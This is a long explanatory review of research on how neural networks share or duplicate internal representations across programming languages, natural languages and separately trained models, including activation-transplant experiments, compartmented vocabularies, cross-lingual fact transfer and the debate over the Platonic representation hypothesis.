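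The researchers used four functions with made-up names. Two were ordinary computations, the number of distinct digits and the difference between the largest and smallest digit. The other two were more unusual. Both add 1 to each digit and sum the results, but one includes every digit and the other counts each distinct digit once. With 10 languages, each function has 90 pairs of different source and target languages, for 360 across the four functions. The researchers transplanted a state only if the model had passed with the same pair of languages when its attention to the example was blocked. RWKV-7 has no attention to block, so it only had to pass the ordinary test.

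| Model | Language pairs that passed the first test | Correct after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 of 360 | 263 of 282 (93%) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 of 360 | 248 of 260 (95%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 of 360 | 173 of 177 (98%) |
| RWKV-7 | 307 of 360 | 307 of 307 (100%) |

The models never wrote the right function without a transplanted state or with random noise in its place. The success rates are high partly because the first test removed the hard cases. Counting those cases as failures lowers Qwen's success rate from 98 to 48 per cent.

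Averaging the states from several source languages worked in 76 of 80 cases for the two ordinary functions. States from single languages produced the function that adds 1 to each digit in 42 of 50 cases, but when Gemma-4-31B received an averaged state, it wrote a plain digit sum in all ten languages, leaving out the unusual step of adding 1. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging common nouns over several languages made the concept clearer. Averaging may therefore help only with content that a model already represents consistently across languages.

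### Is the state a copy of the program?

A model could pass these tests by storing the text of the example and translating it. To check, Christensen and colleagues asked for the function in the same language as the example and counted how often the model reproduced the example exactly. Each cell gives the number of identical programs, then the number of correct ones, out of 40:

| Model | Example visible | Example masked | State transplanted |
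|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 / 40 | 0 / 31 | 0 / 32 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 35 / 40 | 1 / 30 | 1 / 30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40 / 40 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 18 |
| RWKV-7 | 35 / 40 | – | 35 / 40 |

Gemma-4-31B copied the example almost every time when it could see it. When the example was hidden, the model never copied it, but 31 of its 40 programs were still correct. The state at the suffix therefore held enough information to specify the computation but not to reproduce the text. RWKV-7 still copied the example in 35 of 40 cases after the transplant, because a recurrent model's state has to hold everything the model may need from earlier text. RWKV-7's perfect score across languages is therefore weaker evidence of an abstract representation, since the model could have translated a program it still had in full.

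Christensen and colleagues conclude that the state in the other models is neither a copy of the example nor a summary of the prompt. The table rules out a copy, but a short summary such as "count the distinct digits" would produce the same results. Their evidence against a summary comes from the edits for strategy. A model given such an edit usually wrote the same program as when the prompt asked for that strategy in words, as expected if the state were a summary. The exceptions came mainly from pairs of very different languages.

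In one of these exceptions, the researchers took the state for iteration from a Haskell prompt and added it to a prompt for Java. When asked in words for iteration, Gemma-4-31B wrote an ordinary Java loop. With the Haskell state, it wrote a "Haskell flavored" Java function that calls itself and passes along a running total, which is a common way to express a loop in Haskell. The state therefore held information beyond the choice of strategy, and that information was partly tied to the source language. The formula above would need another term for each combination of strategy and language to account for this, so the model does not fully separate strategy from language.

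### Learning a function in Python only

The experiments so far left the models' weights unchanged. Christensen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on each of the four functions with made-up names, using nine Python examples, and then asked them to write the function in the other nine languages. The capable models could write each function in several of these languages, but not reliably in all nine. Pythia learned the functions in Python but could not write them in other languages, even those it could otherwise use.

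This is less surprising for a function like "vantril", the paper's featured example, which only counts distinct digits. A model that can already count distinct digits in ten languages only needs to learn what the new name means. The two odder functions are a better test of whether a new computation carries over, but they too are short combinations of familiar steps.

### When training in one language does not help another

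Improvements in a model's general programming skill are harder to transfer between languages. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its programs pass the tests. Training in Go, PHP or Ruby improved the model's results in that language. Training in one of ten other languages did little to improve those results and sometimes made them worse.

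Wu and colleagues suggest that code lacks the translations that help align human languages. Although a web page may contain the same sentence in English and French, a file of code rarely contains the same program in two languages. Programmers also tend to use different languages for different jobs. This fits the experiments of Doshi and colleagues, in which two artificial languages became aligned only when some sentences mixed them.

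To test the idea, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 142,000 solutions to 3,111 problems before reinforcement learning. One version of the data was in a single language. Another had solutions to every problem in all eight languages it covered. A third covered the same eight languages but had each problem in only one of them, to separate the effect of equivalent programs from that of more languages. After reinforcement learning in C++, the model fine-tuned on equivalent programs did best in Go, PHP and Ruby, none of which were in the fine-tuning data. It also represented equivalent programs more similarly, even in those three languages. The researchers did not intervene on these representations, so they can only hypothesise that the similarity contributed to the better transfer.

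These results are compatible with those of Christensen and colleagues, who used newer and larger models, chose them partly for their ability to code, and tested short functions. A model may also use one representation of a digit sum for every language and still solve hard problems with skills specific to one language. Reinforcement learning could then improve those skills without changing anything the languages share.

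### Other steering experiments, and the role of Python

Two other studies used steering on code models. In many languages, programmers can label a variable with its type, such as number or text, and code models can predict these labels. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, found that directions computed from Python code corrected wrong predictions in TypeScript, and vice versa. The two languages thus share directions that affect the prediction of a variable's type, rather than a whole function. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, estimated a direction for the choice between two programming languages by subtracting average internal states. Adding it made three models much more likely to write in the chosen language, often even when the prompt asked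 for the other one. It thus seems possible to change the programming language separately in a range of code models.

None of these experiments rules out that the part shared across programming languages is based on Python, just as averaging over human languages could not rule out a shared part based on English. Earlier studies disagreed about whether any programming language is central in this way. Comparisons of representations suggested Go and languages related to C, while the models' behaviour suggested Python.

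Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, repeated the comparison in three code models. They corrected for differences in program length and for the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions whatever the input, both of which distort similarity scores. After these corrections, programming languages formed groups, but no language was at the centre of them all. High-level scripting languages were the most closely aligned with English descriptions of the same problems. Diera and colleagues conclude that Python's special role comes from its closeness to English. A model may therefore rely on Python when it turns an English request into code, but not when it converts Java into Haskell.

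## When does a network keep separate copies instead?

Real programs in two programming languages often do different jobs, so when training a code model on one language helps it little with the other, it is hard to tell how much the model should have shared between them. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, avoided this problem by creating "languages" that were identical except for their tokens.

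### One text in several vocabularies

Howe and Wingate started with English web text and a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, each with an ID number. To create a second compartment, they added 16,384 to every ID, so a word with ID 500 in the first compartment had ID 16,884 in the second. Repeating this gives c compartments with the same grammar, facts and word frequencies but no tokens in common. Each compartment received an equal share of the text, and each version of a word started with its own random vector.

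A network could in principle learn English once and store only a little extra information about each vocabulary, but the trained networks fell well short of this. Across six sizes, from 1.1 million to 0.98 billion weights, the final prediction loss rose with the number of compartments. In the 14.7-million-weight model, it was 3.93 nats with one compartment (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 0.15 higher with two and 0.31 higher with four. The 41.9-million-weight model also took 5.0 times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 nats with eight compartments as with one.

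The slowdown was less than eightfold, but that doesn't prove the eight compartments partly shared what they learned. With no sharing, each compartment would learn from only an eighth of the text, yet the slowdown could still be less than eightfold. Each training step used about 131,000 tokens, and an eighth of that may be nearly as good for adjusting the weights.

Howe and Wingate attribute the higher final loss to competition for limited capacity. To test this, they filled the second of two compartments with different kinds of data. Putting English or Russian text there made the network worse at predicting the English in the first compartment, but random tokens did not. The network seems to have used capacity only for data with structure it could learn.

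When all versions of a word started with the same vector, the network learned as fast as with one compartment, even though training could have moved the vectors apart. Howe and Wingate also took a finished one-compartment model and duplicated its word vectors and output weights for up to eight compartments. The loss rose briefly, then returned to its earlier level within 2 per cent of the original number of training steps. A shared solution therefore exists and training preserves it, but training from random starting vectors did not reach it.

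### Learning to translate without sharing

Howe and Wingate tried to show networks that the compartments correspond by replacing part of the data with translation pairs, in which the same passage appears in one compartment and then in another. The networks soon predicted the second half of each pair almost perfectly. But in the 14.7-million-parameter model, the pairs hardly lowered the loss on ordinary text until there were eight compartments. In the largest model, they had to make up half of the data before they helped with eight compartments, and with two they slightly raised the loss.

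A network can complete a translation pair by finding the matching token in the first half and converting it to the other vocabulary. To do this, it has to learn a dictionary, but it doesn't have to use what it has learned about English in one compartment to make predictions in another. Doshi and colleagues' networks had to do this because their mixed sentences replaced phrases instead of repeating them, which may be why mixing worked better.

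Howe and Wingate have no firm explanation for why translation pairs helped only with many compartments. One possibility is that many compartments require too many separate dictionaries. Two compartments need only two, one in each direction, but eight need 56, and converting every vocabulary to a common code would then be much more efficient.

Weight decay alone made almost no difference. When three quarters of the data were translation pairs, however, strong weight decay made the pairs effective with six compartments as well as eight. Another remedy was to reward the network for giving two versions of a text more similar middle-layer vectors than unrelated texts. This removed over 80 per cent of the extra loss with six or eight compartments, 26 per cent with four and none with two. Comparing each text with more unrelated ones did lower the loss with two compartments.

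Most of these experiments were single runs on passages of only 64 tokens, and the loss is indirect evidence of what happens inside a network. Natural data also contain more clues to what different sources have in common. When Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 to 620 million weights on English and Chinese Wikipedia, an ordinary shared vocabulary gave only slightly better predictions than two completely separate ones. Because training was short, they make no claim about larger models.

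Keeping separate copies can also work better than a failed attempt at sharing. In another experiment, a 35-million-parameter model learned facts about 15,000 invented people. Trained only on biographies, it recalled 83.8 per cent of the facts in biography format. Adding the same facts as questions and answers lowered biography recall to 51.5 per cent when the two formats had separate vocabularies, and to 18.8 per cent when they had a shared vocabulary. Recall in the question format was nearly perfect in both cases. The two formats seem to have competed for capacity, and shared tokens made this worse.

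### Facts that do not cross languages

Large models often answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives the example of a model that can say in Arabic, but not in English or Swahili, that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia. The paper concludes that models often store facts in language-specific "silos".

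*ECLeKTic* (2025) tests for this by asking questions in 12 languages about facts that are well known in only one. The paper notes that a model could pass either by storing facts independently of language or by translating them as it answers. A model could also pass because it learned the fact separately from text in the language of the question.

To rule that out, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled what a model read. They took an English model with 572 million weights and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For one version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. The models then chose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones:

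| Persian training text | Correct in Persian, all facts | Facts the model got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Unrelated sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| All mentions of the subjects removed | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subjects mentioned only in neutral sentences | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

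With all mentions removed, the model scored 15.5 percentage points higher in Persian on the facts it got right in English than on the others. This gap was only 3.4 points before any training on Persian, so it can't be only because some facts are easier to guess. Some knowledge transferred, but most did not.

Removing the sentences also removed the Persian spelling of each name, so the model may have failed to recognise Einstein's name rather than to recall where he died. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, accuracy fell further. They suggest that the new sentences taught the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of each person, or that their repetitiveness lowered accuracy. Either effect would make the test unreliable, so it remains unclear how much of the problem comes from failing to recognise the names.

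Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text hardly transferred to Persian. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, the model correctly recalled in Persian about half of the facts it knew in English. Figures from Persian history were usually rare in the English text, and facts about them transferred much less often. These results come from a small model and one pair of languages with different scripts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied a larger model, OLMo-7B, and also found that recall across languages depended largely on how often a fact appeared in the training text.

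### Stored separately, or hard to reach?

A wrong answer in one language does not show that the model lacks the fact in that language. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a question is asked in a second language, large models usually favour the same answer but with less confidence. Suppose the right answer has a score of 3 and two wrong ones have scores of 1 and 0, which gives the right answer a probability of 84 per cent. If all the scores are half as large in the second language, the right answer is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 63 per cent. A single sampled answer will then be wrong 37 per cent of the time, while the most common of many sampled answers will usually be right. Voting would not help if the fact were missing in the second language.

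Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from each of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As they combined more answers, the answers in the two languages agreed more. They estimate that lower confidence fits the results on about 90 per cent of the ECLeKTic questions and 95 per cent of those in a multiple-choice test that mixed languages. The ECLeKTic estimate relies on numerical representations of the answers' text, which may not separate a right answer from a similar wrong one.

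These results are evidence against completely separate storage for each language, at least in the largest models, but they do not show that each fact is stored only once. A few mentions on websites in the second language could create a weak second copy, which would also produce the right answer with low confidence.

A model can share concepts across languages without sharing facts, because concepts such as "city" and "place of death" appear in many sentences in each language, while a particular person's place of death may appear in very few. To answer a Persian question about where Einstein died, a model has to connect his Persian name with what it learned about him in English, retrieve the city and express it in Persian. Any of these steps can fail even if the model uses the same representation of "city" in both languages.

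Some failures seem to occur in retrieval or output rather than storage. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) made one model's recall more consistent across languages by adding vectors to its internal activity, which suggests that the model had stored some facts it could not retrieve. *PolyFact* (2026) found that some answers were in the wrong language, especially proper nouns, which points to a problem with output.

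In other cases, the representations themselves are separate. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 2 million weights on facts about when and where people were born and died. The facts appeared in two artificial languages that used the same tokens for people, cities and years but different tokens for everything else. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in. Their recall in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, and was high only when the two languages had similar representations. One model transferred every year but not every city, so a network can share one kind of fact between languages while keeping some of another kind separate.

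### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise more broadly that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. They call the opposite, which corresponds to factoring, a unified factored representation.

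Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The only possible inputs are the points of the picture, so one can also draw each hidden unit's activity as an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. The researchers then trained a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the first one's output.

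The two networks' hidden units behave differently, although their pictures look identical. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues found that the difference remained when they examined combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these tests because the trained network might have had the same structure spread over different axes, like the rotated points in the earlier example of coordinate alignment.

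A simpler function shows why this matters for later learning. The absolute value of x can be written as

f(x) = k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

with k = 1. If one trains this network on positive numbers until k is 1.1, the slope also changes for negative numbers, because both sides use k. A network with a separate k for each side would learn the new slope only for positive numbers, but would not damage the other side. Damage requires entanglement as well, so that adjusting one side disturbs the other.

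In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks on part of a function or picture, first towards a variation and then back to the original. Unified networks preserved the untrained part much better than ordinary ones, as long as the variation fitted their structure. A new slope too far from the old one could still break the symmetry.

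The trained skull network may reflect its architecture more than training in general. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of Picbreeder networks and retrained the remaining weights from random values, and some units became symmetric. They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others, training the rest further. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units more orderly. Removing the same number of weights in other ways did not make the units more orderly. The result depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed for each picture. Ordinary training can therefore produce some reusable structure in these networks, though less than the Picbreeder originals have.

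A suitable training objective can help too. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first, and penalised the first when this was difficult. The method gave image networks more regular units. With it, a small transformer also generalised on modular division in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone, not counting the training of the second network.

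These results don't show that large language models have fractured representations. The skull network learned only one picture, and that picture came from a network that people had selected over many generations, so the researchers knew a tidy solution existed. Language models have a different architecture and train on many examples of the same regularities. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that either difference might reduce the problem, but expect it to persist where data are scarce.

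Their evidence from large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong each time. GPT-4 did not make this error. An image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures could mean that a model has separate mechanisms for one concept, but a few trials cannot rule out other causes, such as unfamiliar subject matter. By intervening on large models, researchers have found internal states that the models reuse across human and programming languages, but it is still unclear how much these models also duplicate.

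### Conditions that favour copies

The explanation with the strongest support is that networks keep separate copies when contexts overlap too little. The compartment experiments show that networks can fail to share when contexts have no tokens in common, and that giving matching tokens the same starting vectors prevents this. Enough mixed-language text can also connect the contexts. The difference in script may be why Persian facts stay separate from English ones, but this is only a conjecture, since Oji and colleagues did not test a second language written in the Latin alphabet.

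Networks also share less when data for one context is scarce. Doshi and colleagues showed this by making one of their artificial languages rarer. For facts in natural languages, the evidence is correlational because Oji and colleagues did not vary how often each subject appeared. Subjects that English texts rarely mention also tend to be less famous.

Spare capacity might favour separate copies, since a network with room for several has less to gain from sharing, but this is a conjecture. Howe and Wingate's networks failed to share even when they lacked room, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. Song and Ye found that larger networks memorise arithmetic answers before they generalise, but memorising answers is different from keeping several copies of one general method.

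There is experimental evidence for early specialisation, but only in small networks. Blum and colleagues found that models with poor transfer went through an early phase in which sentences in the same language looked more alike internally than sentences about the same fact. They measured this with a score:

unification = average of [similarity between languages / similarity within a language]

The score divides the similarity between languages by the similarity within one language, using sentences about the same fact for both, so similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 would give 0.75. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages. This alone does not show that separation causes poor transfer, because having more facts in both languages raised both the score and accuracy.

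Blum and colleagues propose that a network separates languages early in training when a text's language is easy to recognise and helps to predict the answer. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often, for example, so a network can guess a person's birthplace from the language before it has learned anything about the person. This fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues that networks learn the strongest patterns first. To test their proposal, Blum and colleagues added new facts that made each city and year equally common in both languages. Transfer between the languages improved, even when no fact appeared in both. Transfer fell when they added the same facts in a way that made the frequencies more unequal.

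Large language models may specialise early for the same reason, though this is a conjecture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning has a related effect, so that a model that learns calculus before it has mastered arithmetic develops separate arithmetic shortcuts for calculus. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, which fits this idea. But nobody has shown that changing the order of a language model's training text would prevent these separate copies.

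## Do different models, and people, arrive at the same concepts?

Two models trained separately share no weights, and nothing in their training rewards them for matching each other. If they still arrange their inputs in a similar way, the cause must lie in their data, their tasks or the training method. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that improving models converge on "a shared statistical model of reality" because pictures and texts are records of the same events. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects, which correspond to the training data.

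### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using mutual nearest neighbours, which counts how many of an input's closest neighbours are the same in two models. Models that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than weak models did. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures.

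The highest score between vision and language was 0.16 out of 1, which means that an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours matched. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, chance would give about 0.1 matches for any one pair of layers. The agreement is real but small, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They also give a mathematical argument for convergence, which applies to an idealised world of separate events. Each kind of event produces its own distinct picture and its own distinct word. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. For the best such model, the inner product of two vectors (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) is

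f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

Suppose beaches and seas each make up 10 per cent of events, and 4 per cent of nearby pairs are a beach and then a sea. If the events were independent, only 1 per cent of pairs would be, so the logarithm of the ratio is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a camera and a diary both record every event, the probabilities are the same in both records, so models trained on either arrive at the same inner products.

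The argument fails if one record leaves something out. Suppose the diary uses the word "water" for both seas and lakes. Lakes make up another 10 per cent of events, and 1 per cent of nearby pairs are a beach and then a lake. The value for "beach" and "water" is then log₂ (0.05/0.02), or 1.3 bits, which no longer matches the camera's 2 bits for a beach and a sea. Real captions omit most of what a picture shows, and a picture cannot easily express a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how closely models can agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the agreement between vision and language models.

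### Many tasks, larger models and simplicity

Huh and colleagues argue that larger and better models should converge, first because these models perform more tasks, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Johnston and Fusi's results support this, since their networks learned a more regular code for the underlying variables when trained on more tasks.

But the representations that remain may still differ in shape. Suppose a network computes its outputs as weighted sums of its last hidden layer. If one coordinate of that layer becomes ten times larger and the weights applied to it become ten times smaller, every output stays the same, but the representations of inputs that differ in that coordinate are now further apart. Adding more tasks that use the same layer doesn't prevent this rescaling.

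In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their inputs without a nonlinear step, to demonstrate the problem. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts and checked whether their neighbours and distances agreed within a fixed tolerance. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs agreed at any finite training set size, but with weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

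This result supports another of Huh and colleagues' proposed causes, a bias towards simple solutions, because weight decay penalises large weights. They argue that networks favour simple solutions even without such a penalty, and that larger networks do so more strongly. However, this bias produces convergence only if it leads different networks to the same solution. Weight decay can leave redundant copies in place, as the research on grokking showed. The theorem about natural latents guarantees only that two natural latents determine each other, possibly through a complicated function.

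Ordinary networks may also agree more than the linear theory guarantees. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers and compared their nine-dimensional representations just before the output. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs trained without weight decay agreed on neighbours, although the researchers had predicted that such pairs would not do so reliably.

The remaining proposed cause is capacity. If one representation is best for a task, a larger model is more likely to come close to it. This explanation assumes that models with different training objectives have the same best representation. Shi and colleagues compared two common objectives for learning which inputs belong together, using a model small enough for them to compute the best solution for each. With about 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs of solutions ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same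 order. The distances still differed, and the difference settled at a fixed value as the data grew. Two objectives can therefore produce the same relations on different scales, however much data there is.

Size also seems to matter less than ability. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how a word's representation moves when the prompt changes, for example from a neutral sentence to one about the feelings the word evokes. They compared these movements in other language models with those in Qwen2.5-32B. Agreement correlated strongly with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (0.78), but only weakly with model size (0.31, not statistically significant). On a second measure of agreement, the correlations were closer, at 0.81 with MMLU scores and 0.67 with size. Better training data could explain both higher scores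 and closer agreement.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that capacity alone is unlikely to explain agreement between models, because a measured representation depends on the test inputs as well as the model. Developers also tend to train larger models on more data, which brings more tasks. A trend with model size therefore cannot show whether capacity, data or tasks are responsible.

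### Translating without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same shape, it should be possible to match their spaces without knowing which points correspond. In the earlier example of three words, "cat" and "kitten" were close together, and "truck" was far from both but slightly further from "cat". Given three unlabelled points with the same distances in another model, one can work out that the point far from the other two is "truck", and that "cat" is whichever of the remaining two is further from it. If all three distances were equal, one could not tell which point was which.

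In 2025 Jha and colleagues did this for real models with a method called vec2vec. They used text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search. Vec2vec learns to convert vectors from one model into a common space and then into another model's space, without using any text's vectors from both models. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the translated vectors from the target model's own, while vec2vec learns to make them harder to distinguish. Vec2vec is also trained to preserve the distances between vectors and to recover each original vector when translating back. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the vectors that the target model produced for the same texts.

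This is strong evidence that the two sets of vectors have similar geometry, because the method used only their shapes. The need for conversion shows that the models' coordinates were not aligned. The models had also learned from similar kinds of text with similar objectives, so the result provides little evidence about whether models of text and models of images converge.

### Choosing the best of many layers

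In 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* challenged Huh and colleagues' evidence that agreement grows with scale. It argues that the usual comparisons give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that larger models tend to have wider layers, and CKA is biased towards layers with many units.

The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. The more pairs there are to choose from, the higher the best one tends to be:

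| Layers in each model | Pairs of layers | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.20 |

The 12-layer models seem twice as similar as the single-layer ones, although none of them have anything in common. The table treats the scores as independent, but neighbouring layers in a real model resemble each other. The best score therefore still rises with more layers, though more slowly.

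To correct for both effects, the paper's method shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. After 200 shuffles, it sets a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

corrected = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or 0 if the score is below the threshold. A perfect score stays at 1.

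Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after correction. Thus, more capable language models agreed more with vision models on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

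The paper therefore proposes that models converge on local neighbourhoods, and calls this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. It presents this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

### Can the correction remove a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the correction itself can make the trend in CKA disappear. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours is the same for every pair of layers, but for CKA it is higher in layers whose activity spreads over more directions. The layers with the highest chance level therefore set the threshold for the best score, even if other layers produced that score. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so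 the larger model now appears less similar.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern in three of four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
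| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the scores rose faster than the threshold, so the trend remained after the correction. When the researchers compared only middle layers or only last layers, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any model family. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

That conclusion is fair, but their results don't establish global convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The researchers had also predicted that correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed. Huh and colleagues' procedure limits extreme values before scaling every vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without limiting extreme values, the trends in BLOOMZ's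 middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours. The growth in neighbourhood agreement therefore depends on the method, although it remains after correcting for chance.

Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that neighbourhood agreement falls sharply on large sets of pictures. In Shi and colleagues' test, the median score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score went from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. In a small set, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog on a beach may be any dogs, while in a large set they may all be dogs on beaches, and models that agree on the broad group can differ on the finer one. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the score stayed nearly the same.

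A third study from 2026, by You and colleagues, claimed global agreement after connecting all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by two models' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour. The trees therefore mostly provide the same evidence as the neighbourhoods.

Language models may agree more fully with each other than with vision models. Hu and colleagues compared 23 language models at matching depths, which avoids having to choose a best layer, and used a version of CKA whose chance level is zero. Even with these controls, the models had a similar overall arrangement of concepts. Shifts in one model's concepts between contexts also helped predict the shifts in another model for words left out of the fitting.

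### Does agreement show what the models represent?

Two models that agreed perfectly on all distances might do so because both reflect the structure of the world, or because they learned from the same descriptions of it. If every text in the training data called whales fish, both models would place whales among the fish. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that developers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware, which could also make models alike.

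Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what makes a mental state represent a dog if a horse in poor light can also cause it. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent anything that is either a dog or a dimly lit horse. If two models both confuse the animals in poor light, their representations could match perfectly, but the match would not show which description is right.

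Landau and Keren argue that what an internal state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. If later layers use the state to answer questions about dogs, and fail when a horse triggers it, that is a reason to call its response to the horse an error. Tests of causal reuse can therefore provide evidence about what a state represents that similarity scores cannot. They accept a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on similar statistical structure and the nature of the underlying reality stays open. They also cite the corrected similarity scores as practical support for their objection, but Shi and colleagues' reply weakens that support.

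*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a different objection, that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. Huh and colleagues can answer most of this, because they define the end point of convergence as a representation of the probabilities of events, and two models can represent the same probabilities in similar ways. It is harder to establish whether those probabilities describe the world or only the available records of it.

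### Human categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares models' concepts with people's. It uses three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which participants judged how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fit categories such as "bird" or "furniture". Together the studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers took the representations of these words from more than 40 models and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its cluster.

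They scored the match between clusters and human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. In each model's best layer, the score was about 0.55, so the models recovered much of the human grouping but far from all of it. This figure is somewhat inflated because the adjustment allows for chance in a single comparison but not for choosing the best layer. The exact level of agreement is also uncertain, because the paper reports an average of about 0.45 for the vectors that models assign to words before any context, even though the highest value for those vectors in its detailed table is 0.29.

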